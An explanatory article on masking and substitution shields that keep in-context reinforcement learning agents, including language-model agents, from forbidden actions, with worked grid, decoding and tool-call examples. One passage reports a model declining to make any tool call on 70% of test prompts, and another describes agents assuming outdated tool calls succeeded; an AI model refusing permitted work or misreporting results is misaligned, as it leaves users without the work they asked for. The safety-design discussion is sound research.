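# Masking forbidden actions or replacing them afterwards, for agents that learn in context

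## Agents that learn in context and the rules placed around them

Masking and substitution are two ways of keeping a learning agent from a forbidden action. With masking, a safety mechanism removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With substitution, the agent proposes an action, and the mechanism executes a different one if a rule forbids the proposal. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and researchers first developed them for agents whose neural networks change as they learn. An in-context learner's network stays fixed, and its behaviour changes only because it reads a growing record of its actions and what followed them. A safety mechanism can therefore change what the agent learns by adding to that record or keeping something out of it.

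### States, actions, rewards and episodes

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested agents in Dark Room, a small environment that illustrates the basic terms. The room is a 9 by 9 grid with one goal cell. The part of the *state* that the agent can observe is the cell it stands on. Its *actions* are to step left, right, up or down, or to stay put. After each action, the agent receives a *reward* of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. An *episode* lasts 20 steps, after which the agent starts again from the centre and the goal stays where it was. A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent draws its actions from these probabilities.

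The usual model of such a setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At step t, the agent is in state S_t, draws an action A_t from the policy π(A | S_t), receives a reward, and moves to the next state. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its *return*, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected return.

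In most modern systems the policy is a neural network. The agent learns when an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions that led to reward become more probable. The weights then hold what the agent has learned about the goal, so they have to change again if the goal moves. Retraining is not always practical, because the deployed system may be unable to compute the updates. It can also erase behaviour the agent learned earlier, as Moeini, Kwon and colleagues note in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

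### What changes when the weights are frozen

An in-context learner's policy, π(A | S, H), depends on the history H as well as the state S. H contains the states, actions and rewards of all earlier episodes in the task, followed by those of the current episode so far. The weights do not change after deployment. Suppose the agent stands at the centre of Dark Room with an empty history. It has no reason to prefer one direction, so it wanders. Twenty episodes later it stands on the same cell, but its history now contains a reward in the upper right corner, so the network gives high probability to "up" and "right".

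Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect in-context improvement, meaning that performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the input. Accepting a long input is not enough for a network to qualify. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose testing for the difference by pairing the same observation with two different histories and checking whether the action probabilities shift in the direction that the better evidence supports.

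Researchers only partly understand why this works. The common hypothesis is that the network runs something like a learning algorithm on the history while computing a single action. A more modest explanation is that it recognises which training task the new task resembles and repeats what worked there. Moeini, Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that many early systems did no more than this.

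An experiment by Laskin and colleagues counts against the modest explanation, at least for their own agent. They used a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown payoffs and there is no state to track. The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training, and mostly under even-numbered arms at test. An agent that fell back on familiar tasks would have kept pulling odd arms, but theirs did nearly as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. The result does not show which algorithm the network had learned, and the survey lists the reasons for this stronger generalisation as an open problem.

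### How researchers make such agents

A network does not use its history well by default. Researchers have to train it to do so, and there are three main ways.

*Algorithm distillation*, the method of Laskin and colleagues, trains a network to imitate other learning algorithms. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded everything it did, from the unskilled first episodes to the skilled last ones. They collected 2,000 of these learning histories for each of the Dark Room environments. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict each action from the history before it and the current observation, minimising −log P(action | history, observation) summed over the data. Since the behaviour in the data keeps improving, the network can predict the next action well only if it infers from the history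 how good the policy was and what a slightly better policy would do. As a control, the researchers trained agents on expert behaviour alone, which shows no improvement, and in most settings these agents failed to learn in context. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network without learning histories. For each training example, they drew a task, a data set of interactions with that task, and one state, and trained the network to predict the best action in that state. The data set can come from random behaviour because the label supplies the right answer. In a new task, the data set starts empty and the agent fills it with its own interactions. The agent explores even though the network was not trained to explore. With little data, many actions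 might be the best one, so the network spreads its prediction over them, and an agent that draws from this prediction tries different actions. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this amounts to posterior sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. The drawback is that someone has to work out the best actions for the training tasks.

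The third and oldest way trains the network by reinforcement learning over many tasks. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, several episodes in the same task. They kept the memory between episodes and cleared it only when a new task began. At each step the network received the new state, the last action, the reward and a signal for the end of an episode. Training maximised reward over the whole series of episodes, so the network could gain more by using the first one to explore. The tutorial *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as learning at two speeds, with slow changes to the weights across tasks and fast adaptation of the memory within one task. After training, only the memory continues to adapt.

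Duan and colleagues compared a network that learns in context with the Gittins index, a classical method proven optimal for a closely related setting. On short bandit runs, with 5 arms and 10 pulls, the network collected 6.7 units of reward on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index. On longer runs, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell somewhat behind, collecting 438.9 against 463.7.

In all three recipes, the action in the training record is the one the environment received. A safety mechanism that swaps actions at run time can make the two differ, and the network was not trained on such histories.

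### Agents that read their own transcript

Language models can also learn in context from reward, without special training for it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) let a model attempt a task, scored the attempt, and put both the attempt and its score, labelled "Reward", into the next prompt, repeating this for many rounds. The answers improved as the transcript grew on the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance fell when the researchers left out the rewards or shortened the transcript, as one would expect if the model were learning from both. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found the same ability on classification tasks in models from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. However, the process was unstable without corrective steps,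 and the models reasoned poorly about their own errors.

Run and Ding count a language model as an in-context reinforcement learner only if it acts repeatedly, gets feedback, and changes later decisions in response to that feedback. An agent that operates a computer and consults the results of its earlier commands meets this definition, but a chatbot that remembers a user's name does not.

Many language agents keep a digest of past episodes rather than a full transcript. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a separate module updates a text memory after each task, using the record of the task and sometimes the reward. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second model reads the earlier episodes and writes guidance, which is the only thing the acting model carries into its next attempt. If a safety mechanism intervenes during an episode and the memory or guidance omits it, the acting model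 has no trace of the intervention next time, even if the original log recorded it clearly.

### Costs, budgets and why safety cannot wait

A conventional agent can make its mistakes in a simulator and finish learning before it is deployed, but an in-context learner learns by trying actions on the live task. It knows least at the start, when its history is empty. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues conclude that safety limits have to hold throughout the adaptation as well as for the resulting behaviour. Most earlier work on in-context learning did not meet this stricter requirement, because the standard methods had no way to use a safety signal.

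Their way of stating the demand is the constrained Markov decision process. After each action the environment returns a *cost* as well as a reward, and the user sets a *cost budget*, written δ, for the total cost of one episode. Over K episodes, the aim is to

maximise E[G(1) + … + G(K)], subject to E[C(k)] ≤ δ for every episode k,

where G(k) is the return of episode k, C(k) is its total cost, and E stands for the expected value. The limit covers each episode separately, so careful behaviour later on cannot make up for a reckless start. It is still a limit on an expected value, and a single unlucky episode may exceed it. SCARED, the agent that Moeini, Kwon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning over many such tasks, reads the costs in its history and also receives the unspent part of its budget as an input.

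A budget influences what the agent tries to achieve without ruling out any particular step. With a budget of 5, for example, an agent may incur an average cost of 5 per episode. Blocking instead limits what the agent is able to do. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between reshaping the reward so that unsafe actions look unattractive, adding a cost with a limit, and stopping unsafe actions at run time. They note that penalties alone do not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring. The component that blocks actions is called a *shield*, and it checks each action against a rule that defines which actions are forbidden in the current state.

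Agents that learn in context can work together with rules placed around them. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a shield around the frozen SCARED agent and varies the budget.

### SafeDarkRoom

The benchmark for that work includes SafeDarkRoom, a more dangerous version of Dark Room that serves well as a running example. SafeDarkRoom, from Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, has the same 9 by 9 grid but adds 25 obstacles, so nearly a third of the 81 cells are hazardous. The agent can move onto an obstacle, but it incurs a cost of 1 each time. It starts at the centre and sees only its own position, not the obstacles or the goal. Reaching the goal yields a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 30 steps. The agent gets 50 episodes in one room, or at most 1,500 steps. SCARED can read a history of 1,500 steps, so all of the agent's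 experience in the room fits.

The test rooms deliberately differ from the training rooms. In training, the probability that a cell contains an obstacle or goal falls with its distance d from the centre, in proportion to e^(−0.5d). At test, it rises with distance, in proportion to e^(0.5d). An agent that searched only where goals were common in training would mostly fail, so agents have to use their history to succeed.

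If the columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 9, the centre is (5, 5). Suppose there is an obstacle just to its right, at (6, 5). An agent without a shield steps right and hits the obstacle. Its history now holds the entry "state (5, 5), right, reward 0, cost 1". When it returns to (5, 5) in the next episode, it can read this entry and go another way. Such an agent can locate obstacles only by running into them.

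### Masking and substitution on the grid

A shield added to this setup has a map of the obstacles and enforces the rule that no move may end on one. As Koenighofer and colleagues stress, shields generally need some model of the environment like this. How good the guarantee is depends on the model. The check is easy on the grid because the shield only has to look one step ahead and the agent can always stay put. In other environments, the shield may have to look much further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge.

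A masking shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. At (5, 5) it removes "right", and the agent chooses among left, up, down and staying put. A substituting shield checks the action after the agent proposes it. It allows "up" but replaces "right" with a fallback action, such as staying put. Alshiekh and colleagues named the two designs *preemptive* and *post-posed* shielding, and Koenighofer and colleagues call them pre-shielding and post-shielding. With either design, the agent never lands on (6, 5), so the entry with cost 1 never enters its history. The shield prevents the accident but also removes the evidence from which the agent would have learned about the obstacle. Whether anything replaces that evidence depends on what the agent is told.

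Whether the agent receives information about the rule is a separate design decision from when the rule is applied, although the literature tends to treat them as one. The preemptive shield of Alshiekh and colleagues gives the agent information about the rule at every step by listing the safe actions. They note that an agent with a post-posed shield need not know it has one. The two designs differ in both timing and information, so any difference in the agent's behaviour could come from either.

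Nothing forces the pairing. A masking shield can work silently, by deleting "right" from the probabilities after the network has computed them and leaving the network's input as it was. A substituting shield can announce every replacement. The rule is *disclosed* if the agent's input shows that it acted, and *silent* if not. For the agent at (5, 5), the combinations look like this:

| | Disclosed | Silent |
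|---|---|---|
| **Masking** (before the choice) | The input lists "right" as unavailable. The agent picks from the other four actions. | The shield deletes "right" outside the network. The history shows an ordinary choice of some other action. |
| **Substitution** (after the choice) | The agent proposes "right" and the shield executes "stay". The history shows both, or a message about the replacement. | The agent proposes "right" and the shield executes "stay". The history shows one action and no sign of a replacement. |

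All four combinations keep the agent off the obstacle equally well, so the choice between them depends on how they affect learning, transparency and exploration. Depending on the combination, the agent may come to treat "right" at (5, 5) as harmful, useless or merely unavailable, or it may learn nothing about it. Transparency is whether the agent can tell from its input that a rule, and not the room itself, produced what it sees. A shield can prevent pointless attempts, or it can use up steps on proposals that never take effect. *Regret*, the reward lost over a number of rounds compared with always taking the best available action, measures this effect on exploration.

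## Masking: removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses

A masking shield can act on the network's numerical outputs, on its input, or, with a language model, on each piece of text as the model writes an action. These options differ in whether the network receives any sign of the rule and whether the agent is forced to follow it.

### A mask on the network's outputs

A policy network first produces one unbounded score per action, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. A mask m contains a 1 for every allowed action and a 0 for every forbidden one, and the shield adds its logarithm to the logits z before the softmax:

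π′(a | s) = exp(z_a + log m_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b + log m_b)

Allowed actions keep their scores because log 1 is 0. A forbidden action's score becomes minus infinity, the value of log 0, so its exponential is 0. Suppose the network gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule forbids the first. The other two probabilities sum to 0.5, and dividing each by that sum gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). The second action remains one and a half times as likely as the third.

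Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, write the mask in the same logarithmic form, but their next formula omits the division and leaves each allowed action at its old probability. In the example, the probabilities would then add up to 0.5.

Programmers usually replace the forbidden logit with a large negative number such as −10⁸. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) show how this affects training, using an example with four equally likely actions. Masking one action raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. It also changes the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the logits. If the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without a mask and (0.67, −0.33,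 0, −0.33) with the third action masked. The third value is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the forbidden action in that state.

An output mask acts after the network has finished computing, so it gives the network no information about which actions are possible. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained with a mask on Craftax, a game with 43 actions, some of which are rarely possible, such as descending a staircase. The internal activations for states where an action was possible and states where it was not stayed correlated at about 0.8 or higher, so the networks had hardly learned to tell the two apart. When the researchers withdrew the true mask, the return of their strongest masked agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón saw a milder drop in a strategy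 game, from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. Their mask covered only part of each action, so their agents still had to learn some of the rules.

An in-context learner's weights don't change after deployment, so it can learn about a rule only from its input, and an output mask adds no information about the rule to that input. Suppose the agent in SafeDarkRoom is at (5, 5) and the network gives "right" a probability of 0.5. The mask removes "right", and the agent goes up. In the next episode, the history shows a step up from (5, 5) and no attempt to go right, so the network may well give "right" a probability of 0.5 again. The agent stays safe only because the mask removes the action every time.

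A mask changes the agent's policy more when the allowed actions had less probability to begin with. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the distance between the masked and original distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) as log(1/α), where α is the total probability of the allowed actions before masking. In the example with three actions, α is 0.5 and the distance is 0.69. If a frozen network instead gives "right" 0.98 and each of the other four moves 0.005, masking "right" raises each of the others to 0.25, and the distance is 3.9. The mask preserves the ratios between the remaining moves, but training did little to make those ratios accurate, so the agent now moves almost at random.

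### A list of allowed actions in the input

The shield can also put the result of the rule into the network's input. For a language model, this may be a sentence listing the permitted actions or a shorter list of *tools*, which are functions (such as sending an email or deleting a file) that the model calls by writing a name and arguments. Such a list shows what is available but does not always show that a rule removed something, because a list of ten tools looks the same whether or not an eleventh exists.

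Listing the allowed actions in a model's input does not stop it from writing an action that is not on the list. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) showed ten language models 10 tools from a registry of 100 and gave each model 60 prompts designed to provoke bad calls, through each of two interfaces. In the first, the prompt described the tools and the model wrote its call as free text in JSON. In the second, the programming interface restricted the output to a schema, a formal description of the tools and their arguments. The models called tools that did not exist 34 times through the first interface and 3 times, all by the two weakest models, through the second.

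Bad calls of every kind, including real tools with invented or mistyped arguments, were far more common. With free text, the rate ranged from 13% of prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 to 57% for Llama-3.1-70B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did about as badly. Part of the difference between the interfaces comes from refusals, though. With the schema, Claude Opus 4.8 made no call on 70% of the prompts, so it had fewer chances to make a bad one.

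Most of these bad calls used a real tool with the wrong arguments. Calls to real tools missing from the list are closer to choosing a masked action, and Iyer found almost none. But each prompt was a single request with no history, while an in-context learner may have a history full of successful calls to a tool that the shield has since removed. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a related failure, in which agents whose knowledge of tools dates from their training keep calling outdated ones and assume that the calls worked. Old calls in the history could plausibly cause the same failure.

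A list of allowed tools restricts an agent only if something checks the agent's output against it, and the details of that check matter. Iyer tested a validator that compared a call's arguments with the tool's schema but did not check whether the tool existed. It let every invented tool through, because an invented tool has no schema to violate. A router that accepted any name within one character of a real tool's name let through about a third. The check also has to run before any component that decides on permissions, because that component has no entry for an unregistered tool.

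When a checker enforces the list, the restriction is both disclosed to the agent and binding. However, the checker acts after the agent has chosen, so the designer still has to decide what to do with a proposal that fails. Restricting the output while the model writes, as the schema interface does, avoids most such failures.

### Blocking tokens as a language model writes

A language model writes an action as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a new probability distribution for each one. *Constrained decoding* applies an output mask at every token. If a grammar defines the allowed outputs, a parser checks which next tokens can still lead to a complete, allowed output, and the decoder blocks the rest. The extra computation no longer slows decoding much. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to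 those of unconstrained decoding for Java, Go, Python and JSON.

This kind of mask does not show the model the rule, but it affects the network more than a mask on a single choice does. The model computes each token from the ones before it, so a token forced by the mask becomes part of the input for the rest of the action.

The larger problem is that masking token by token changes which actions the agent takes, even among the allowed ones. Suppose a model starts a command with "delete" with probability 0.6 and with "read" with probability 0.4. "Read" is complete and allowed. After "delete" the model writes "temp", which is allowed, with probability 0.1, and "all", which is forbidden, with probability 0.9. There are two ways to remove "delete all":

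| Command | Model without a rule | Conditioned on allowed commands | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete all | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| delete temp | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| read | 40% | 87% | 40% |

Conditioning removes the forbidden command and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The allowed commands have a total probability of 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46, so "delete temp" gets 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. Token masking works from left to right. At the first token the decoder blocks nothing, because "delete" can still begin an allowed command, so the model writes "delete" 60% of the time. At the second token the decoder blocks "all", which leaves only "temp". "Delete temp" therefore rises from 6% to 60% and becomes the most frequent command.

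Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct probability of the next token w after a text x:

Q(w | x) ∝ P(w | x) · c(xw)

P is the model's own probability, and c(xw) is the probability that the model would finish with an allowed text if it continued unconstrained after writing w. In the example, c is 0.1 after "delete" and 1 after "read", so the weights are 0.06 and 0.40, which again gives 13%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same formula and calls c the survival probability. Token masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever it is above zero, so it ignores how likely an allowed ending is.

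The error therefore has no upper limit. As *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out, the decoder commits to a beginning even when nearly all of the model's likely continuations are forbidden. If "temp" had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, conditioning would give "delete temp" a probability of about 0.015%, while token masking would still give it 60%.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, and without constraints it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under token masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that assigns every string the same probability.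 Each of the 17 allowed strings should have a probability of 1/17, but token masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Several methods reduce the distortion. They all aim to keep the ratio of probabilities between any two allowed outputs the same as in the unconstrained model, a condition that *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, samples repeatedly, records how much probability led to forbidden endings, and lowers its estimate of c accordingly. It converges on the correct distribution, but it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* lets the model write an unconstrained draft before applying the mask. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to allowed tokens, so the mask changes less.

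A simpler remedy is to let the model write a whole command, discard it if it is forbidden, and try again. This gives "delete temp" its correct probability of 13%. It takes about 2.2 attempts on average in the example, but many more when most of what the model writes is forbidden. The distortion also disappears if the shield masks complete actions, as it does on the grid, where "right" is a single choice. If an agent learns in context, the distortion also affects the history it learns from. After ten rounds of token masking, that history might contain six instances of "delete temp", all recorded as the agent's own choices.

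### Verbalized action masking in chess

In *VAM* (verbalized action masking), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a list of allowed moves that appears in the prompt and changes from one attempt to the next. The prompt gives a language model a chess position, all the legal moves, and a list of the moves currently allowed. The model reasons in text and then writes one move in a fixed notation. A program checks that the move is well formed, legal and on the allowed list. If the move fails any of these tests, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

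The mask M becomes part of the state, so the agent chooses its action based on the pair (s, M). An allowed action earns the usual reward, and a separate rule determines the next mask from the state, the action and the current mask. An action outside the mask earns only a penalty. A finite penalty strongly discourages forbidden actions. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives them zero probability.

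The researchers used the changing mask to make the model explore. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish scored every move, and the highest-scoring move became the target. The model then produced 8 answers. If none contained the target, the program removed every allowed move the model had just tried and asked again with the shorter list, for up to 4 rounds. The list could never become empty, because the target was never removed.

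Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on chess positions from a set of 100,000. They compared VAM with GRPO without the shrinking list. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. On 10,000 puzzles kept out of training, VAM was more accurate at both sizes, and the 3-billion model with VAM beat the 7-billion model with plain GRPO. The models trained with VAM also lost less value per move in full games against Stockfish.

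This is good evidence for the shrinking list but weaker evidence for putting a mask into words. Both groups of models read a list of legal moves, and they differed only in whether the list was pruned. The pruned moves were legal, so the mask served exploration, not safety. The gains came through the weights, which GRPO updated on the answers from every round. A frozen agent could use the same prompt, and removing moves it has already tried would still force it to try others, but the chess results do not show that it would choose better later.

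The prompt also described the allowed moves as a shortlist of the most relevant, often promising candidates. This description could be misleading after a round of pruning, because the program had removed moves only because they had already been tried. An agent that sees a mask can infer something about the task that the designer did not intend.

### Action sets the network never met in training

VAM can train its network to work with changing lists. A frozen in-context learner must rely on its earlier training, and the standard training method gives it little ability to handle such changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained by algorithm distillation, which imitate other learning algorithms. These networks have one output per action, and each output had become tied to a particular meaning, so performance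 dropped when the researchers shuffled the actions or swapped in new ones. Training on shuffled actions did not help. The network could not run at all with a larger set of actions, because it had no outputs for the additional ones.

A logit mask avoids the second problem. The network still computes scores for all five moves on the grid, and the shield discards one of those scores. But the network was not trained on a task where the move it scores highest is never taken, and nothing in its input indicates that the move is now blocked.

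Sinii and colleagues built Headless-AD, a network that takes the action set as an input. They removed the output layer, which had fixed the number of actions. Each action receives a random vector as its label, and the input begins with the labels of all available actions, followed by the history. The network outputs a vector, and the agent chooses among the available actions according to how similar their labels are to that vector. Because the labels are random and change throughout training, the network cannot memorise what they mean and has to work it out from the history.

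Headless-AD was trained on bandit problems with 4 to 20 arms and tested, with frozen weights, on problems with up to 50. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling, a strong standard algorithm, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. In a version of Dark Room where each action was a sequence of three moves, it was trained on 50 sequences and kept its performance on 75 new ones and on all 125 together.

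One of their control experiments comes close to comparing a mask the agent is shown with one it isn't. They left the list of labels out of the input but still let the agent choose only from the available actions. The score fell to 0.91 with 20 arms and 0.55 with 50. In Dark Room, where the agent has many episodes to come across every action, the average fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. So a frozen learner can benefit from seeing its action set, mainly when there are many actions and little time to try them. The result probably overstates how much a list would help an ordinary agent, because with random labels the list also identifies which vectors stand for actions. A network with five fixed moves already has that information.

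Sinii and colleagues kept the action set the same throughout each test, so they did not test a mask that changes during a test. A shield's mask can change at every step, as it does when the agent on the grid walks away from one obstacle and towards another. They also warn that the agent learns what a new action does by trying it, so it may perform a harmful action before learning that it is harmful. A list of available actions therefore protects against harm only if someone has already removed the harmful ones.

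### What masking requires and where it breaks

Every form of masking requires knowing which actions are allowed before the agent proposes one. A program can check the five moves on the grid against a map, and it can list the legal moves in chess exactly. This is harder when actions have many parts. Huang and Ontañón cite the game Dota 2, in which an agent has 1,837,080 possible actions. In their own strategy game, they masked only the choices of unit and target, so agents could still give a valid unit an impossible order. No program can list every command that a language model might type into a computer. A designer can limit the agent to a short menu of commands, block tokens that a grammar doesn't allow, or check each command once it is complete.

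The information must also be available at every step. Zabounidis and colleagues partly address deployments where it is not by also training the network to predict the mask during training, when the true mask is known. In Craftax, their best agent had a return of 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The predictions were 99% accurate, which may be enough for a game, but in a safety mask the remaining 1% can include forbidden actions marked as allowed, so a predicted mask cannot give the guarantee of an exact one.

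When an action is a number, such as the thrust of a rotor, there is no list from which to strike an item. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, compute a safe region of the action space for each state and make the agent act inside it. They tested three methods:

- The *ray mask* shrinks the whole action space towards the centre of the safe region until it fits.
- The *generator mask* lets the agent choose a point in a cube, which a matrix then maps into the safe region.
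- The *distributional mask* sets the probability outside the region to zero and samples from what remains, as a logit mask does for discrete actions.

The ray mask computes the executed action as c + (d_safe / d_all)(a − c). Here a is the action the agent picks, c is the centre of the safe region, and d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe region and to the edge of the action space. For example, if a steering value can range from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.2 to 0.6, the centre is 0.2. If the agent picks 1, the distances are 0.4 and 0.8, and the executed value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The ray mask also alters safe actions, so if the agent picks 0.4, the executed value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

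This makes the boundary between masking and substitution less clear than for discrete actions. The network selects one number and the environment receives another, as in substitution, but the change follows a fixed formula and applies to nearly every action. Stolz and colleagues note that the ray mask can be treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, and that the training gradient is the same either way. But the choice matters for an in-context learner, because it determines whether 0.4 or 0.3 goes into the history.

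In a simulated walking task with a limit on power, agents trained with the ray and generator masks earned average returns of 1,942 and 1,444. The average was 235 when the environment instead replaced forbidden actions with random allowed ones. On two drone tasks, the masks did about as well as replacement, so masking is not always better. The distributional mask, which is the most similar to the logit mask, was too slow for the walking task because it took about 170 times as long to compute as unmasked training.

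All three methods assume that someone can compute the safe region and that it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but must not drive straight ahead, has two separate safe regions, and these methods cannot represent both. The computation can also fail if the shape used to describe the safe region is too simple. When Stolz and colleagues described a drone's safe region with a separate interval for each rotor, their computation often found no solution.

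Finally, the set of allowed actions may be empty. The formula for the logit mask then divides zero by zero. The common implementation hides this error because it sets every logit to −10⁸, so the softmax makes all actions equally likely and the agent executes a forbidden action at random. In constrained decoding, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* notes that the usual algorithm assumes at least one allowed next token and otherwise has to backtrack. Unlike a decoder, which can delete tokens and start again, an agent cannot undo a step it has already taken in the world. A masking shield therefore needs either an action that is always allowed, such as staying put on the grid, or a way to look far enough ahead to keep the agent out of states with no allowed actions.

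## Substitution: replacing a forbidden action after the agent proposes it

A substituting shield checks only the action that the agent proposes, so it can work where no program could list the allowed actions in advance. When it rejects a proposal, it needs only one allowed action as a replacement. The rule for choosing the replacement determines the policy executed in the environment. Resampling, one such rule, produces exactly the policy that a mask would.

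### One step under a substituting shield

Suppose the agent in SafeDarkRoom stands at (5, 5) with an obstacle to its right. One step then runs as follows:

1. The network reads the state and the history, and the agent proposes "right".
2. The shield looks up (6, 5) on its map and finds the obstacle.
3. The shield selects a replacement, such as "stay".
4. The environment receives "stay" and returns the same cell, a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.
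5. The system adds an entry to the history, which may contain "right", "stay" or both.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the middle of this sequence as a formula:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

Here a is the proposed action. The safety function φ equals 1 if the shield can verify that a is safe in state s. The shield may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The replacement function ψ returns a safe action for s.

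This shield runs the check once, whereas a mask has to run it for every action. A designer can turn any masking shield into a substituting one by picking one action from the mask's list of allowed actions, preferably the agent's proposal if it is there, as Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. The reverse does not hold, because knowing that a car can safely brake does not reveal which other manoeuvres are safe. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a known safe fallback may be the only option when there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions.

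### Replacement rules and the policies they produce

Allowed proposals pass through unchanged, so an allowed action b keeps its own probability and gains some from the forbidden ones:

executed(b) = π(b) + Σ π(a) R(b | a), summed over the forbidden actions a

R(b | a) is the probability that the shield executes b after the agent proposes a. In the earlier example, a network gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is forbidden. The rules differ in how they distribute the 0.5:

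| Replacement rule | Executed policy | What the shield needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fallback (here the third action) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | One action known to be allowed |
| Random allowed action | (0, 0.55, 0.45) | A way to draw allowed actions |
| The agent's next-ranked action | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | A ranking from the agent |
| Nearest allowed action (here the second) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | A distance between actions |
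| Lowest predicted cost (here the third) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | A cost estimate for each action |
| Resampling | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | Further proposals from the agent |
| Refusal with an error message | Depends on the agent's reaction | An agent that can read the message |

A fixed fallback can turn the agent's least favoured action into its most frequent one, as it does here. The effect is stronger when the agent gives a forbidden action most of the probability. If "right" is forbidden and the network gives it a probability of 0.98 and every other action 0.005, a fallback of "stay" keeps the agent in place 98.5% of the time.

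A random replacement raises the probability of every allowed action by the same amount, which encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent has learned. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) lists the two most common replacement methods as using a fallback controller and drawing from the action space until a safe action turns up. The second method is easy to confuse with resampling, but resampling draws from the agent's own policy each time, whereas uniform draws from the action space ignore the agent's preferences.

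Replacing a forbidden action with the agent's next-ranked action follows the agent's preferences more strongly than a mask does. The second-ranked action gets a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, because it receives all of the forbidden action's probability. This assumes that the agent ranks actions by probability.

*Projection* executes the allowed action closest to the proposal. It suits numerical actions, such as the earlier steering value, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is safe from −0.2 to 0.6. A proposal of 0.4 stays at 0.4, whereas the ray mask would change it to 0.3, and a proposal of 1 becomes 0.6. If the agent proposes all values equally often, 40% of the executed values are exactly −0.2 and another 20% are exactly 0.6. Krasowski and colleagues note that projection explores the edge of the safe set far more than its interior, and that discrete actions may have no usable measure of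 distance between them. On the grid, for example, it is unclear whether "up" or "stay" is closer to "right".

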